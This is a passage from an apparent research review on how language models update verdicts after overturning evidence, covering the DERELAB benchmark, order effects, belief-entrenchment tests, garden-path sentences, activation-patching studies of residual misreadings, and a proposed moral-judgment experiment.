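The fire in the burglary story overturns the earlier conclusion rather than just making it a little less likely. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this kind of revision using general rules and exceptions. In a simplified example, things called deraws normally float, and Kit is a deraw, so the model should conclude that Kit floats. If a later message says that Kit is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion. The invented words keep the model from relying on remembered facts, and a program works out the correct answer after every message.

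The main measure, the gap, is the model's accuracy on updates that support the conclusion minus its accuracy on updates that defeat it, counting only updates that arrive when the model has just answered "yes". A separate measure, the anchoring rate, is the share of cases in which the model kept its initial answer although the correct answer had changed. The table gives results for the rules-and-exceptions problems.

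| Model | Gap, in percentage points | Anchoring rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 67 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 1 | 3% |

GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model run here without reasoning, answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating updates. On a second set of problems, about properties that members of a category inherit, its gap was only 25 points and GPT-5-mini's was close to zero. The difficulty therefore depends on the kind of reasoning a problem requires as well as on the model.

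Sadhu and colleagues describe the gap as confirmation bias, but a simpler tendency to say "yes" could also produce it. A model that always said "yes" would get every supporting update right and every defeating one wrong, for a gap of 100 points, regardless of its earlier answers. The yes/no biases in moral judgment make this a serious possibility. Replacing the model's earlier "yes" with a planted "no" would help separate the two explanations. The gap also nearly disappeared when Qwen3-32B reasoned first, which suggests that some models were failing to work out the consequences of an exception rather than resisting them.

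After each answer, the model had to say whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B usually recognised that a defeating update weakened the conclusion, but often failed to change the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these updates correctly but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

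Most of the models tested on the reversed version, which asked about the effect first, did worse. Qwen3-32B's gap without reasoning rose from 67 to 82 points, and its share of correct labels fell from 80% to 41%. Answering the main question first had apparently helped it classify the update.

In ethics, labeling a new fact as "weakening" and keeping the same answer would not always be a mistake. A reader could accept that a burglar's poverty weakens the case for blame and still blame the burglar. In *DERELAB*, keeping the conclusion is an error because the program establishes that the update defeats it. A moral experiment needs a case like the fires, where readers largely agree that the late fact is decisive.

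Some models also reacted to facts that should have changed nothing. When a conclusion had already been defeated, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 84% of irrelevant but negative-sounding updates as weakening it further. In the problems about inherited properties, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of updates about an unrelated branch of the hierarchy, while GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time. A low rate of spurious changes is good only if the model also changes its answer when it should, and GPT-5.1 did very badly at this in the rules-and-exceptions problems.

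### When early or late information counts for more

Asch's trait lists can be used to test for primacy in language models. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) wrote 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one list began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, were asked which candidate in each pair to interview. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose good traits came first 65.5% of the time and the other candidate 31% of the time. Gemini chose each equally often, and Claude refused to choose, usually pointing out that the two were the same.

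The models then rated each candidate alone, from 1 to 5. This is closer to Asch's design, in which each group heard one list.

| Higher rating | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When order mattered, the last traits usually counted for more, the opposite of Asch's result. GPT-4o reversed its preference between the two tasks. Choosing between two lists that are visibly rearrangements of each other evidently measures something different from the impression a single list leaves. The many equal ratings may also hide small effects that a five-point scale cannot register.

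Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model from 2026, shows clear primacy in another task. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave it two short documents that recommended different things, such as the project-management methods Agile and Waterfall, and asked which to use. Each of 13 word pairs appeared in both orders and with the labels swapped, so that a preference for a particular word would cancel out. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by 1.4 to 5.9, depending on the wording. The effect was strongest when the documents were identical except for the recommended word.

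A document's label mattered more than its position. In the version that compared the two most cleanly, presenting a document as a recent team update instead of an official guideline multiplied the odds that its recommendation was followed by about 8, while putting it first multiplied them by about 1.7. A model may therefore need to be told which information is newer or more reliable, because it will not necessarily infer this from the order.

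The next table sets these results beside others on factual tasks.

| Task | Models | What counted for more |
|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting documents in one prompt | Gemma 4 e4b | The first |
| One informative item among nine neutral ones | Ibis0, Qwen3 | An item in first place |
| Good and bad traits, one list at a time | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The last traits, when order mattered |
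| Documents spread over eight messages | 15 models from 2025 or earlier | The first and last, over the middle |
| Successive messages about an arithmetic answer | All models measured | The last |

The second row comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* The effect there was largest in a version of Ibis0 that outputs a probability without writing any text. The last row comes from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes both effects with one number, a. If a belief is a running total of evidence, on the same logarithmic scale as the cashier's doublings, then

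new total = (1 + a) × old total + strength of the new evidence

When a is 0, order makes no difference. A negative a makes the old total fade at each step, which produces recency, and a positive a makes it grow, which produces primacy. Setting a to −0.5 halves the old total at each step, as the reader who underweights existing beliefs does in the cashier's case. Every model measured on the arithmetic task had a negative a.

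Across these studies, recency tends to appear when conflicting evidence arrives in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues also found recency when moral considerations arrived this way. Primacy appears more often when a single prompt contains short, interchangeable items, or one informative item among neutral ones. The association is loose, since the trait lists arrived in one prompt but produced recency, and Cheng and colleagues report primacy with evidence that arrived in rounds.

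The two effects may have separate origins. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained small models to recall lists. A model that processed text strictly from left to right, as chat models do, recalled the start of the list especially well, but one that could process the list in both directions did not. The study links recency to training data in which the useful information is often recent. Both causes could affect the same chat model, with the task determining which is stronger. Recalling a word is very different from judging an act, so this is only a possible explanation for order effects in verdicts.

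The order of evidence can also affect how long a model stays wrong. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from a series of observations. When the least informative observations came first, it remained confident for longer while learning little. Its final estimate could also depend on the order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, always reached the same estimate. A moral story that opens with several bland instalments might have a similar effect.

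### Using these tests where there is no answer key

Some of the designs transfer easily to ethics because they compare a model's answers with each other. An experimenter could tell the burglary story in instalments, collect a verdict after each, and repeat the whole story in a final message. If the last verdict is harsher than the one the model gives to the same message in a fresh conversation, the earlier exchanges have influenced the verdict. The experimenter could then hold back the moral question until the last instalment, as MINT did with the diagnostic question, to find out whether the early verdicts were responsible.

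The sizes of the errors transfer less well to ethical verdicts. A slope of 0.48 on questions about favourite authors does not show how far a model under-revises a verdict, and the 39% drop on programming and other tasks reflects the work of repairing a long answer.

Another approach looks for patterns in a model's revisions that a rational reader would not show. If you are 70% sure of something and already expect the next piece of evidence to make you surer, you should be surer now. The direction of your next revision should therefore be unpredictable from your present belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle, which statisticians call the martingale property, to detect what it calls belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to revise in favour of the view one already holds. The test fits a line across many questions:

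change in belief = constant + slope × starting belief

According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a slope of zero is rational, a positive slope indicates entrenchment, and a negative slope indicates over-reaction. Suppose a model starts some stories 80% sure that the person is to blame and finishes them at 90% on average, and starts others at 20% and finishes them at 10% on average. Its belief changes by +10 and −10 points from starting beliefs 60 points apart, so the slope of change against starting belief is 20/60, or about 0.33, which indicates entrenchment.

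The biochemical study also compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. It measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of blame. For a rational reader, the squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. Llama 70B's readings for the brewery worker went from 1 to 0, then to 0.5, then back to 1, so the squared changes add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Uncertainty was zero at the start and the end, and a rational reader who was truly certain at the start would not have moved at all.

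The first of these tests could easily give misleading results on moral stories. If an experimenter picks only stories in which a late fact clears someone who looked guilty, even a sensible reader will give a high probability of guilt at first and a low one at the end, and the slope may be negative. Random variation in the first answer can also make the slope negative. To avoid these problems, the experimenter would need to include many stories without a twist and average the first verdict over several runs. Both tests also treat the verdict as a probability, so they suit questions of fact better than ratings of wrongness.

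## Garden-path sentences and what a model keeps of an abandoned reading

Garden-path sentences also have right answers, because the grammar eventually rules out the first reading. Researchers can then check whether a model still keeps any of that reading. These sentences are the closest well-studied parallel to the story of the burning houses, and they are short enough for researchers to look inside a model and find where it keeps the old reading.

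### One sentence, word by word

The standard example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods."

1. "While the man hunted" opens a clause about a man hunting. The verb can take an object, as in "hunted rabbits", or do without one.
2. "The deer" comes next. No comma has closed the clause, so readers take the deer to be what the man hunted.
3. "Ran" needs a subject, and the deer is the only candidate.
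4. The reader now has to make the deer the subject of "ran" and also stop treating it as the object of "hunted". The sentence leaves open what the man was hunting.

*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) found that readers often do the first half of step 4 without the second. Participants read such sentences, answered questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence. Many confidently answered yes. The researchers concluded that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation, in which part of the first reading survives alongside the corrected one.

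Some of those answers have a simpler explanation. If a man is hunting and a deer bolts, readers can reasonably guess that he was hunting the deer. To test this, Christianson and colleagues compared the garden-path sentence with "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", which allows the same guess but never makes the deer the object of "hunted". Readers gave the wrong answer more often after the garden-path sentence. They also gave it more often when a longer phrase ("the deer that was brown and graceful") delayed the correction, and when the first reading was plausible (the deer ran into the woods) rather than implausible (the deer paced in a zoo).

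Other sentences leave less room for guessing. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna dressed herself, so it is wrong to answer that she dressed the baby.

Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to study why the first reading of a garden-path sentence lingers. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, they attribute it to competition between two representations of the sentence's structure. On this account, a reader can work out the right structure and still be influenced by the wrong one.

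### The same questions for people and models

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and language models the same questions. People saw each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. They scored 95% on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, and 37% on questions about the tempting misreading.

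That 37% includes reordered sentences, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which have no garden path. Where the verb could take an object and the misreading was plausible, people scored 13% on the garden paths and 19% on the reordered versions, so most of their mistakes on the garden paths would have happened without the garden path. The scoring was also strict, because it counted "no" as correct when the best answer was "not necessarily".

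Verbs like "wash" give a cleaner comparison because "the boy washed", with no object, means that he washed himself. The table shows some of the models' scores on these verbs.

| Model | "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" and similar | "The dog barked loudly while the boy washed" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 51% | 87% |
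| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 92% | 99% |

People also did worse on the garden paths with these verbs. But the models could access the whole sentence and had no time limit, so neither forgetting nor haste explains their mistakes. A tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain them either, because the models made similar mistakes when Amouyal and colleagues asked them to split each sentence into two. Nearly all the models split more than 90% of the reordered sentences correctly, but all of them did worse on the garden paths.

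These models date from 2024 or earlier. In a follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same researchers tested 31 models on four types of garden path and three other difficult structures, such as clauses nested inside clauses. GPT-5, set to reason only briefly, scored 47% on the garden paths and 94% on the rest. The researchers suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

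The evidence for this is weak for sentences like the one about the deer. GPT-5 scored 32% on them, but it did no better on the reordered versions, so it was probably guessing what the man hunted. On the other three types, it scored higher when the wording removed the ambiguity.

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the deer type from 32% to 87%, but Qwen3 8B's score fell from 28% to 1% when it reasoned before answering.

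*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning that the early-2025 model DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers, used 114 of these sentence pairs. It reports that the reasoning was typically 200 to 300 tokens (words or parts of words) longer for a garden path than for its reordered version. The model also wrote more about the sentences that people found harder. This link with human difficulty was at least as strong for the reordered sentences, which need no reinterpretation, so it doesn't show that the model was reinterpreting sentences as a human reader would. On some of those simple sentences, the model also debated repeatedly and at length whether the verb had an object.

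### How an abandoned reading affects the next sentence

A model can answer a question correctly and still be influenced by the reading it gave up. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested for this by measuring how a garden-path sentence affects the next sentence. The method comes from an experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the first sentence had prevented the misreading. The misreading had apparently made them more likely to produce an object, even though the first sentence had ruled that reading out.

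Ding tested 24 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The newest were released in 2025. After each sentence, Ding measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to "While the nurse washed the baby," or "While the nurse washed, the baby". The two differ only in where the comma falls, and the baby is the object of "washed" only in the first.

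A missing comma or a particular verb could affect this choice without any misreading, so Ding used four versions of the first sentence.

| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

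Only the top-left sentence invites the misreading. Ding calculated its lasting effect, which the study calls the residue, from the log-odds of an object in the next sentence:

residue = (hunted − slept, without commas) − (hunted − slept, with commas)

The first bracket removes the effect of the missing comma, because both of its sentences lack one. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the verb.

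The residue was positive in all 22 models given the main set of sentences, and clearly positive in 21. On average, it multiplied the odds of an object by about 2.1. For comparison, Ding used "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object, and that sentence multiplied the odds by about 2.6. On the logarithmic scale, the abandoned reading had 76% of the effect of a correct one. The residue was smaller on a second set of sentences (a typical factor of 1.4) and larger on those of Christianson and colleagues (2.9).

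Two more controls test other explanations for the residue. A model might learn from the first sentence that this writer leaves out commas. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma, but "they" can't be the object of "hunted". When the garden path was compared with this sentence instead of the one with a comma, about two-thirds of the residue remained. The model might also be responding to the string "hunted the deer" alone. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains that string, but the deer can't be the object, and the effect was typically only 12% as large. It was larger in some of the stronger models, reaching 45% in Llama 3.1 70B, so the string may explain part of the residue there.

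The effect also appeared in text the models wrote. When 12 of them continued fragments like "While the nurse washed", the residue raised the share of continuations with an object by 5 percentage points on average.

### Where the model keeps the old reading

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's state, and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the states of other tokens. Chat models are causal transformers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that in these models each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using the next token while it is being trained to predict it.

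By the time the model reads "ran", it has already computed the states of "the deer", and later words cannot change them. These states are the same as in the sentence where the deer is the object, because the two sentences are identical up to that point. The model can represent the correction only in the states of "ran" and the words after it.

This doesn't settle which states the model uses later, since it could use those of "ran into the woods" rather than the outdated ones. To find out, Ding used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's states with states from a different input and measures what changes. In nine models, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is plainly the subject. Each model then recomputed the rest of the sentence, and Ding measured how much of the residue remained.

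| States replaced | Residue left, nine models combined | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the deer" | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| "ran into the woods" | 101% | 194% | 189% |

In the two largest models, replacing the states of two words removed almost all of the residue, although about a fifth could remain within the margin of error. Replacing the states of the later words removed none of the residue and, in those two models, nearly doubled it. The models were therefore drawing the old reading from states they had computed before the correction.

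Replacing states could disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the misreading. To check for this, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with others that also treated it as an object, taken from the same sentence after an unrelated opening. Between 70% and 111% of the residue survived in the seven models tested, so the effect of replacing states came mostly from the reading that the states contained, not from the replacement itself.

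### An adaptation that works against the residue

A garden path also has the opposite effect of making the next one less surprising, because the model adapts to sentences of this kind turning out to have no object. Ding measured how improbable "cried" was to each model in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". The residue should make "cried" more surprising, because it favours the baby as an object, while adaptation should make it less surprising. On average the two effects nearly cancelled, but "cried" was clearly more surprising in five models and clearly less surprising in four.

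To separate them, Ding kept the opening of the first sentence, which causes the misreading, and changed only the ending. In three of the five models tested, a more surprising ending led to more adaptation. In the other two it made no difference, as Ding had predicted from earlier results.

Because of this adaptation, simply repeating the human experiment would have missed the residue. After a garden path, up to 29% of the models' continuations were new garden-path sentences with no comma. These count as having no object, so seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models appeared to use fewer objects after a garden path than after the version with a comma. When Ding left those continuations out, all 12 models used more objects after a garden path.

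A test of moral verdicts could miss a residue in the same way. After a late revelation, a model might keep some of its initial suspicion but also become more cautious about suspecting anybody, and the two effects could cancel out in its average verdict.

### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

A garden-path sentence only suggests the reading that it later corrects. Ding also tested text that states something outright and then withdraws it, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control had the same correction, but its first sentence put a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting, so both versions mentioned both days. The 200 items covered dates, cities, professions and other details.

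In eight of nine models, the withdrawn value still had some influence. The odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were between 1.8 and 9.6 times higher than in the control. Only Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model, moved away from the withdrawn value. The effect is relative, so a model can show it and still assign "Monday" a much higher probability. Many of these models were not trained as assistants. They predict how a text will continue, and people sometimes repeat a mistake after correcting it.

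Most of the models kept the withdrawn value in a different place from the abandoned reading. When Ding blocked the final answer from attending to the withdrawn statement, the old value still influenced the answer in six models. That influence disappeared when Ding blocked all the later words from attending to the statement, so the words in between, including the correction itself, had evidently carried the old value forward. In Llama 3.1 70B and two of the Qwen models, the answer depended more directly on the old statement.

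Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than deleting the text it corrects. If someone tells a chatbot a story and then notices a mistake, editing the original message or starting a new conversation is therefore safer than adding "actually, it was my brother who said that".

### Why the start and the end of a text have more influence

The one-way flow of information may also contribute to order effects. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows mathematically that a model favours the two ends of its input before it has learned anything. A small example shows why. Suppose a text has three tokens and each one takes an equal average of itself and everything before it, roughly as an untrained model does. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's state. In a second layer, the last token again averages all three, but the first token has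 already contributed to the other two. Its total share is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or 61%.

Real models also have residual connections, which carry part of each token's state unchanged to the next layer. (The name has nothing to do with Ding's residue.) If each layer keeps half of the old state and takes the other half from the average, the last token keeps much more of its own content.

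| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers of averaging | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half the old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row has a U shape, with the least influence in the middle, which gave the "lost in the middle" problem its name. Chowdhury found the predicted shape in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2 0.5B, and a broad U remained after training.

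Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, find the same two forces in trained models, where the causal mask favours early tokens and residual connections favour recent ones. The way a model encodes the distance between tokens can strengthen the preference for recent ones. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, their theory matched the measured influence of each position with an average error 85% lower than that of a theory without residual connections.

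Training matters as well. *Lost in the Middle* trained small models to recall lists and also disrupted their attention sinks, opening tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention whatever they contain. This removed the advantage of early items but barely affected recall of the last few. Its largest model, with a billion parameters, had a much weaker U shape than the others.

None of this predicts whether a particular verdict will show primacy or recency. Chowdhury measures how strongly each position influences the output, not how well the model uses the information there. Architecture alone can't explain why Tennant and colleagues found recency between messages but not within a single message, since each model's architecture was the same in both formats.

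Ding's residue also differs from positional bias, which concerns how much influence a position in the text has regardless of the words there. The residue depends on what the model had read by that position, because it concerns what the model stored there.

### A moral garden path

Ding's design can be adapted to a moral story. Here is one in two instalments:

1. While her father slept, Ruth took the heart pills from his bedside table and flushed them down the toilet.
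2. An hour earlier, the pharmacy had phoned to warn her that the bottle contained the wrong drug and that one pill could kill him.

Ruth seems to be putting her father's life at risk in the first instalment, but the second shows that she has probably saved it. The model computed its states for "flushed them down the toilet" before it processed the phone call, just as it computed those for "the deer" before it processed "ran". If the earlier states contain something like "a daughter harming her father", and the model uses them in its verdict, that verdict will assign Ruth more blame than if the phone call had come first.

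The position of the phone call could affect the verdict without any misreading, so besides comparing the two orders, the experiment needs a version of the act that invites little blame, such as driving the pills back to the pharmacy. The following ratings, from 0 (no blame) to 10, are invented to show the calculation.

| What Ruth does with the pills | Phone call last | Phone call first | Difference |
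|---|---|---|---|
| Flushes them down the toilet | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Drives them back to the pharmacy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The residue is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. To judge whether that is large, the experimenter needs to compare it with a story in which the first reading is right. If the phone call was only about opening hours and the model rates Ruth's blame at 9 for flushing the pills, the same calculation gives (9 − 1.0) − 0.5 = 7.5, so the abandoned reading would have 20% of the effect of a correct one. Ding's results give no reason to expect a figure near 76% for verdicts.

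If verdicts do carry a residue, several other things should follow:

- **Delay.** Adding a few neutral sentences between the two instalments should increase the blame that remains, as a longer phrase about the deer made people's misreading more persistent.
- **Retelling.** Repeating the first instalment after the second should reduce the blame, because the model would process the second copy with the phone call already in view. Deleting the first copy should reduce it further. GPT-4o's results with repeated instructions in Laban and Hayashi's experiment fit this pattern, although its own earlier replies were also still there.
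- **Patching.** In an open model, replacing the states of the first instalment with those from the version that starts with the phone call should lower the blame.

Ding's main result, though, is about the sentence after the garden path. The closest moral equivalent would be a verdict on somebody else. Suppose the model reads about Ruth and then about Omar, who lets himself into a neighbour's garage and wheels out a bicycle. A residue of the abandoned suspicion about Ruth would make the model more likely to judge this a theft. Adaptation would make it less likely to, because the last suspicious act it read about had an innocent explanation. These effects could cancel out, so an experimenter would have to vary how surprising the explanation of Ruth's behaviour is while keeping her act the same.

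### Reasons to doubt the analogy

Working out which noun goes with which verb is very different from judging an act. Grammar rules out the first reading of the deer sentence once "ran" arrives, whereas the first reading of Ruth's story was a reasonable guess about her motives. A model might store the grammatical role of "the deer" in the states of those words but not judge Ruth until somebody asks it to. It would then have every instalment available, and there might be no early verdict to persist.

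Not all of the findings generalise, even within grammar. Ding tried a second kind of garden path, "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", in which readers first think the student forgot the solution. A residue appeared in 19 of 22 models, but it was tiny. The test may have been insensitive, because even a real object had little effect in it. The adaptation did not appear. If these effects vary this much between two kinds of sentence, they could easily be absent from moral verdicts.

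Ding also asked the models "Did the man hunt the deer?" and compared their answers with the residue from the same sentences. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, sentences with more lingering "yes" answers did not have a larger residue, which weakens the case for linking a residue to a wrong answer. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, and both measures were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if there had been one. A model could therefore carry a residue of its first view of Ruth into the next story and still judge her correctly, or blame her wrongly for some other reason.

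The choice of models also limits Ding's results. Patching requires access to a model's internal states, so Ding couldn't test closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and even the largest model tested is much weaker than the best of late 2026. Ding also scored the models without letting them reason first. Reasoning greatly improved both GPT-5's comprehension of garden paths and Qwen3-32B's handling of overturned conclusions. It can't change the states of the early words, but it lets a model restate the story in light of the ending, for example by writing "Ruth destroyed the pills because they were dangerous", and base its verdict on that sentence instead.
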